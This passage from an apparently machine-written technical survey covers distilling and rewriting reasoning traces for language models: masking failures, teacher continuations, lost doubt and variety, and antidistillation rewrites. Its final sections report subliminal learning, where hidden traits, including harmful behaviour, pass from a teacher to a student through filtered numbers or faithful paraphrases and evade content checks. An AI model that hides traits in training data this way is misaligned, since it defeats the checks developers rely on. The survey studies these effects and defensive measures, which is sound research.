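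Tao and colleagues also added about 4,000 failed trajectories in which the agent had found the right file but not fixed the bug. This raised the smaller student's score from 41.0% to 42.2%, which is further evidence that some failures are worth keeping. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) applies the same kind of masking to an image-editing agent, which is shown its teacher's unsuccessful edits but is not trained to reproduce them.

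### Writing a better continuation

Masking the bad steps in failed trajectories works because a strong teacher wrote the trajectories, so the remaining steps are still better than the student's own. The student learns less from its own failed attempts, since it already takes most of the good steps in them. For those attempts, it is more useful to add a better action at the point of failure, much as InT supplies a better step in a mathematical argument.

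Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model with 314 billion parameters, describes how the developers use failed trajectories to create corrected training examples. They first train a preliminary model and look for the decisions that tend to go wrong in its failed trajectories. They generate related tasks and obtain corrected actions or continuations that follow from the preceding history. They combine these examples with complete trajectories and other data in the final training set. They then discard the preliminary model and train the final one from the pretrained checkpoint.

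The description does not include a test with and without the corrections, so Motif 3's performance is not evidence that they help. The corrections address the preliminary model's mistakes, some of which the final model might never make. Motif Technologies applies the loss only to the assistant's responses, but those could include the faulty steps before a correction unless the pipeline masks them separately.

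The methods differ in whether they change the text or only the loss:

| Method | Change to the text | Change to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slinko and colleagues | None | Excludes harmful steps in failed trajectories |
| Tao and colleagues | None | Excludes steps that caused tool errors |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues, masking | Removes memory lookups from the prompt | Excludes responses that depend on the memory |
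| Liu, Xu and colleagues, rewriting | Removes memory lookups and replaces the reasoning, but not the actions | Excludes responses without an accepted rewrite |
| Motif Technologies | Adds new actions or continuations | None described for faulty earlier steps |

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), from Stanford and New York University, provides the measurements that the Motif 3 report lacks, though on smaller tasks. A student first trains on complete teacher demonstrations and then attempts the tasks itself. The teacher takes over at a random turn. The loss covers only the teacher's turns, but the student's earlier turns remain in the prompt. As with Motif 3, the final student starts again from the original model and trains on the combined data.

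A few teacher turns were usually enough, even without checking whether they led to success. Short continuations beat the best result from complete demonstrations on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, and on a set of command-line tasks. They also reduced the estimated cost of running the teacher by 20% on HotpotQA and 83% on the command-line tasks. On HotpotQA, the benefit levelled off after two or three turns. On ALFWorld, five turns worked better than one and used 22% fewer teacher tokens than continuing to the end, with little loss of accuracy.

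The HotpotQA experiments also tested whether the teacher should continue only the student's failed attempts. With training limited to successful continuations in both cases, this gave about the same accuracy as continuing every attempt. It also cost 30% less and left 36% fewer tokens to train on. Continuations of attempts the student would have completed anyway therefore added little.

In that experiment the teacher takes over at a random turn, which may come well before or after the mistake. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more targeted version for an agent that operates a phone or computer screen. The teacher scores each of the student's steps and takes over when one is wrong. This should waste fewer teacher turns, but it depends on the teacher recognizing mistakes, which Slinko and colleagues' critic did poorly.

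## Errors, lost variety and inherited habits

Earlier sections described rewrites that reach the right answer for the wrong reasons, and rewriters that already know the answer and take shortcuts to justify it. Even a rewrite with sound reasoning can be a poor training target, because it may leave out checks that the student model needs when it works alone. A set of such rewrites may also be less varied than the originals, and training on them can pass on traits of the rewriter that no reader could find in the text.

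### Reasoning without doubt

A model working without the solution has to detect its own mistakes. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe" before they recheck a step or try another approach. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied how these expressions of doubt change when the solution is in the prompt. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then had the model answer each problem with different material in the prompt and counted occurrences of ten marker words, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check".

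| Material in the prompt | Correct | Average tokens | Doubt markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| The model's own rewrite of the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The number of markers fell by 95% when the full solution was in view. Much of that drop came from shorter responses, but the markers also became only a third as frequent relative to response length.

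Kim and colleagues then used SFT to train the same model on its own correct responses. The model generated one set of 800 from the question alone and the other from prompts that included the full solution.

| Targets | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written from the question alone | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

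This experiment has the control that Peng and colleagues' study of hinted traces lacked. The student wrote both sets of targets and every answer was correct, but only training on the rewrites did serious damage.

The loss of doubt may not be the whole cause. The unaided responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the rewrites about 2,000, so the student may have learned to stop too soon. To test the role of doubt, Kim and colleagues penalized the marker words during GRPO, even in correct answers. Accuracy fell, though by less than under on-policy self-distillation. The responses also became shorter, so this test does not fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

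An example from on-policy self-distillation shows how a missing check can lead to a wrong answer. The problem asks for the number of ways to fill a 2×3 grid with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. The self-distilled student correctly derived that the digits in each column must sum to 9 and that the top row must sum to 8. It then dropped the top-row condition, counted 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 grids, and checked only that the example in the question fitted. A student trained with GRPO kept both conditions, tested several grids and found the correct answer, 45.

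Short, confident reasoning does less harm when the test problems resemble the training problems. Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation shortened responses and raised accuracy on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question. In mathematics, training on 128 problems or fewer quickly raised scores on those problems and made responses up to eight times shorter, but accuracy on unseen problems fell, most of all with the smallest training sets. This damage may not show up at all in a test drawn from the training tasks.

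Asking the rewriter to express uncertainty helps only a little. It raised the average number of doubt markers from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below 182.5, and on-policy training with that prompt still made the student much worse. Showing the rewriter less of the solution looks more promising. Without the solution's trace, the model kept 88% of its doubt markers and still solved 78% of the problems. Leaving out the trace also reduced the harm from on-policy training, but the student still finished below its starting level on new problems. Kim and colleagues did not try SFT on rewrites made this way.

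Expert solutions usually have no such trace, but showing them to a rewriter can still cause problems. Mendes and colleagues found that Qwen3 corrected itself less often when given an expert solution. The best-supported remedy is to use the student's unaided correct answers wherever they exist, as Zhao and colleagues do, and to rewrite only the rest. This does not help with problems that the student never solves.

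### Steps that lose their context

Deleting the doubtful passages from a finished trace can do even more damage. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, tried to teach concise reasoning by filtering traces from two teachers, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The filter scores each token by how its log-probability compares with the rest of the trace:

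zₜ = (log pₜ − mean) / standard deviation

The filter removes tokens with low scores. In a trace whose token log-probabilities have a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, a "Wait" with a probability of 0.05 scores −3.2. A model tends to be uncertain both when it catches a real mistake and when it repeats itself without making progress, so the filter cannot separate the two cases. It removed more than 90% of the self-correction markers, cutting the average per trace from 8.5 to 0.6 for Phi-4 and from 33.3 to 3.2 for Qwen.

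After filtering, the remaining steps no longer followed from one another. Suppose a teacher reasons from A to B to C, finds that C is wrong, and therefore moves to D. If the filter removes C and the correction, the student is trained to write D directly after B, without the reason for choosing D.

Zeng and colleagues report that scores fell by 33 to 51 points after SFT on these traces. However, they use a simple average of four mathematics tests for the untrained models and an average weighted by test size for the trained ones. The untrained models also seem to have had a higher token limit, since their responses averaged more than the stated limit of 8,192 tokens. The paper's main results include scores for the same untrained models under that limit, which allows a fairer comparison using the simple average throughout.

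| Student | Before training | Filtered Phi-4 traces | Filtered Qwen traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4 | 28.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 31.0 | 25.4 |

The losses are still between 31 and 42 points. Of the Qwen traces, 71% also began with stock phrases and 18% had no final answer in the expected format. The Phi-4 traces had almost none of these faults, so they are the better test.

Many of the wrong answers were endless loops. One student miscalculated 6.25 − 0.49 as "6.25 − 0.25" and repeated the expression 286 times. Such loops look confident because they are highly predictable. In the wrong answers of the 4-billion-parameter student trained on Phi-4 traces, 89% of tokens were more probable than the average for the response, compared with 81% in its correct answers. Before training, this share was lower in wrong answers than in correct ones. A developer who filtered this student's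 output by confidence would tend to keep the wrong answers.

The experiment has no student trained on the unfiltered traces. Earlier sections showed that intact traces from a strong teacher can also make a student worse, so the filter may not have caused all of the loss. The filter also only deletes text. A rewriter could shorten the same passage and keep the connection, for example by writing "C fails when n is even, so use D".

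As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues propose reinforcement learning on complete responses, where each correction stays next to the mistake it corrects. One version of their method discourages low-confidence passages only after a correct response exceeds a length budget. It shortened Qwen3-8B's responses from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, and accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. The 8,192-token limit favours shorter responses, but this is less of a concern in a comparison with ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, where both methods reached 42.3% accuracy, GRPO with 4,461 tokens and the modified version with 2,023. However, two smaller models collapsed into repetition when the pressure to shorten their answers became too strong.

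### Same information, less to learn

A rewrite can keep nearly all the information in a trace and still teach less. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, did this deliberately. Their aim was to let a company show users its model's reasoning while making that reasoning less useful for training a competing model. GPT-4o made two changes to each trace, and the final answer stayed the same:

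1. It turned self-talk, such as "Hmm, let me check", into plain statements.
2. It moved intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that supports them.

The rewritten traces stayed close to the originals. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, 91% of the original text had a match in the rewrite, compared with 18% for summaries. The average cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and rewritten traces was 0.95. Most of the 31 survey participants judged the two versions about equally informative.

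The table gives average scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench (a programming test) and GPQA-Diamond.

| Student | Number of traces | Original | Rewritten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17,000 | 32.4 | 25.9 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,000 | 49.9 | 42.3 | −7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17,000 | 46.0 | 35.8 | −10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17,000 | 60.8 | 49.8 | −11.0 |
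| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 69.8 | 63.7 | −6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 114,000 | 56.1 | 43.6 | −12.5 |

Every student did worse on every test when trained on the rewritten traces instead of the originals. A larger training set did not make up for the loss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.6% after training on 114,000 rewritten traces and 49.9% after training on 17,000 original ones. The two sets contain different problems, but Ding and colleagues found the same pattern when they sampled subsets of different sizes from the larger one. They do not give the students' scores before training, so the results do not show whether training on the rewritten traces helped at all.

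The result is also evidence that a more probable trace is not always easier to learn from. Throughout training, students gave words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" a lower probability than the average token. Removing these words should make a trace more probable on average, yet the students learned less from it. Ding and colleagues argue that the words matter because improbable tokens have large gradients. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, leaving improbable tokens out of the loss helped a student that already knew the material well.

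The second change may explain more of the damage. A student that has to state a conclusion before deriving it has the same difficulty as when an expert skips a step, because the derivation comes too late to help. Ding and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so we don't know how much of the damage each one caused.

One precaution is to tell the rewriter to put each derivation before its conclusion and to leave useful self-talk alone. The evidence that this is enough is weak, because people's solutions remained poor training data even after they were revised to follow the order of discovery, as the first section reported. It is safer to train a small student on a sample of the original and rewritten targets before converting the whole dataset. Similarity scores can't replace that test, since these rewrites scored well on them.

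### Measuring lost variety

A single rewriter may explain every solution in the same way, which is why Wang and colleagues rewarded diversity. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) measured a related effect in instruction-tuned models, the kind that usually do the rewriting. These models normally receive requests inside a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark the user and assistant roles. The study compared five models' responses to the same instruction with and without the template.

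For questions and stories, the measure of variety is the average distance between responses to the same prompt:

D = average over pairs (i, j) of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

Here eᵢ is the vector that an embedding model gives response i. If all the responses mean the same thing, D is 0. For open requests, such as recommending a book, GPT-4o reduced each response to a label, such as the title. The second measure is the entropy of those labels:

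H = −Σ P(label) log P(label)

Yun and colleagues define this score as H divided by the logarithm of the number of different labels, a ratio that cannot exceed 1. Their published scores go up to 4.8, so they evidently left out the division.

Responses were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the template doubled the average distance for one set of short stories from 0.19 to 0.38 and raised the entropy of book recommendations from 1.49 to 4.03. With natural logarithms, that entropy increase is equivalent to going from about 4 equally common titles to 56.

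This is indirect evidence about rewriting, because the models were answering open requests, not rewriting solutions. A solution in the prompt leaves a model much less freedom, with or without a template. In a more direct measurement, Kim and colleagues found that the average entropy of their model's next-token predictions fell from 0.385 to 0.218 when the model was shown the solution. If they used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to a drop from 1.47 to 1.24 equally likely tokens at each position. Rewrites of a solution would therefore tend to be more alike than unaided solutions to the same problem.

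That measurement does not show how similar the rewrites of different problems are. A developer could measure this by calculating D over a sample of targets before and after rewriting, ideally with an embedding that captures style as well as subject.

Students can also inherit the narrower predictions. On-policy self-distillation lowered the same model's entropy on its own responses from 0.378 to 0.248, whereas GRPO raised it slightly to 0.401. However, the entropy of Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off stayed at about 0.10 under self-distillation.

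The easiest remedies for lost variety have limited effects. Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature added less variety with the template than without it. Asking for creativity helped on most tasks but usually produced less variety than the plain prompt, and choosing among several chat templates made little difference. Removing the template increased variety the most but reduced accuracy. A Llama-3.2-3B model trained with the template scored 39.4% on GSM8K with it and 23.9% without it. A rewriter that loses this much accuracy would produce fewer usable targets.

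Training without a template from the start avoided much of that loss. The resulting model gave more varied responses on eight of nine tasks and scored 43.6% on GSM8K, although its HumanEval score fell from 16.5% to 12.8%. Of the remedies, Wang and colleagues' diversity reward has the most direct evidence in rewriting, because removing it lowered their student model's scores.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

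A student can also pick up preferences that its training data never mention. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait, then used the numbers to train a student that started as the same model. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher trained to behave harmfully also passed on that behaviour through numbers.

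Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether paraphrases have the same effect, which brings the experiment much closer to rewriting. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, from 0 to 1, and they kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 and had no words related to the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

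The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with a student trained on paraphrases from a model without the special prompt. The effects were smaller for elephants (2.6 points) and wolves (2.1 points), and the 3.6-point rise for owls could be chance. When a teacher prompted to love dolphins faithfully paraphrased insults about them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

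The teacher's prompt was unusually strong, because it told the model to put its love of the animal into its answers. The statistical tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs. No person checked the full set of paraphrases, so slight differences in meaning may remain, although a second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases on unrelated subjects.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A prompt about loving cats shifts the model's internal activations in a consistent direction, which they calculate as

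v = average over prompts x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

where h is the model's internal state. This shift slightly changes the probabilities of all kinds of text, including numbers. A student that trains on the text reduces its loss by learning a similar shift, and the preference comes with it. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction v from the teacher while it wrote the data, the students hardly acquired the trait.

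The explanation also accounts for why a shared base model matters. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, so a shift that helps one model predict its own numbers should not help another. Shifting OLMo along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had generated with that trait, but directions did transfer between two versions of OLMo-3-7B.

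### Which rewriters carry the risk

An unmodified copy of the student should be the safest rewriter, because it has no preferences that the student lacks. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, such a copy paraphrased sentences insulting dolphins or eagles, and training on the paraphrases did not significantly change the student's preference for either animal. The rewriting prompt could still cause a shift. Blank and colleagues found that students learned even random directions, so a student might also learn the general shift that seeing a solution causes in the rewriter. This might help explain why students adopt an informed rewriter's confidence, but neither study tested it.

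The risk is greatest when the rewriter shares the student's base model but has had different training or a different system prompt, as with later versions of the student or teachers from the same model family. A trained adapter, like the one Wang and colleagues use, also makes the rewriter differ from the student, although the rewards used to train it have no obvious link to harmful traits.

A rewriter from a different model family than the student is less likely to pass on traits through hidden patterns, but it can still pass them on through the content of the text. Gisler and colleagues cite earlier work in which preferences passed between different models through ordinary answers, because associations with the trait had survived filtering. They did not test faithful paraphrases across families themselves. Another drawback of using a different family is that its text will usually be less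 in-distribution for the student.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to rewritten demonstrations. In the paraphrasing experiment, teacher and student saw the same prompt, whereas a rewriter sees the original solution and the student does not. Gisler and colleagues cite a finding that the effect weakens when the prompt is reworded between teacher and student. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only when they trained with LoRA, not when they trained all the weights, so the effect is more relevant to the many rewriting experiments that use LoRA than to large-scale post-training.

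Reading or filtering the rewrites is not a reliable defence, because these paraphrases had already passed strict checks. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each example and testing that model for unwanted traits, though they did not evaluate either measure. Blank and colleagues' results offer a way to estimate which known traits are likely to spread. In Qwen, adding the direction v to an untrained model failed to produce a preference for four of the 16 animals tested, and students did not acquire those four preferences either. Removing v from the rewriter prevents most of the transfer, but developers can do this only for traits they already suspect.

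Tests of the student also need to cover more than the rewriter's known traits. *Subliminal Learning* measured whether the student acquired its teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on number sequences often moved towards a related trait instead, and a test for only the original trait can miss that change.
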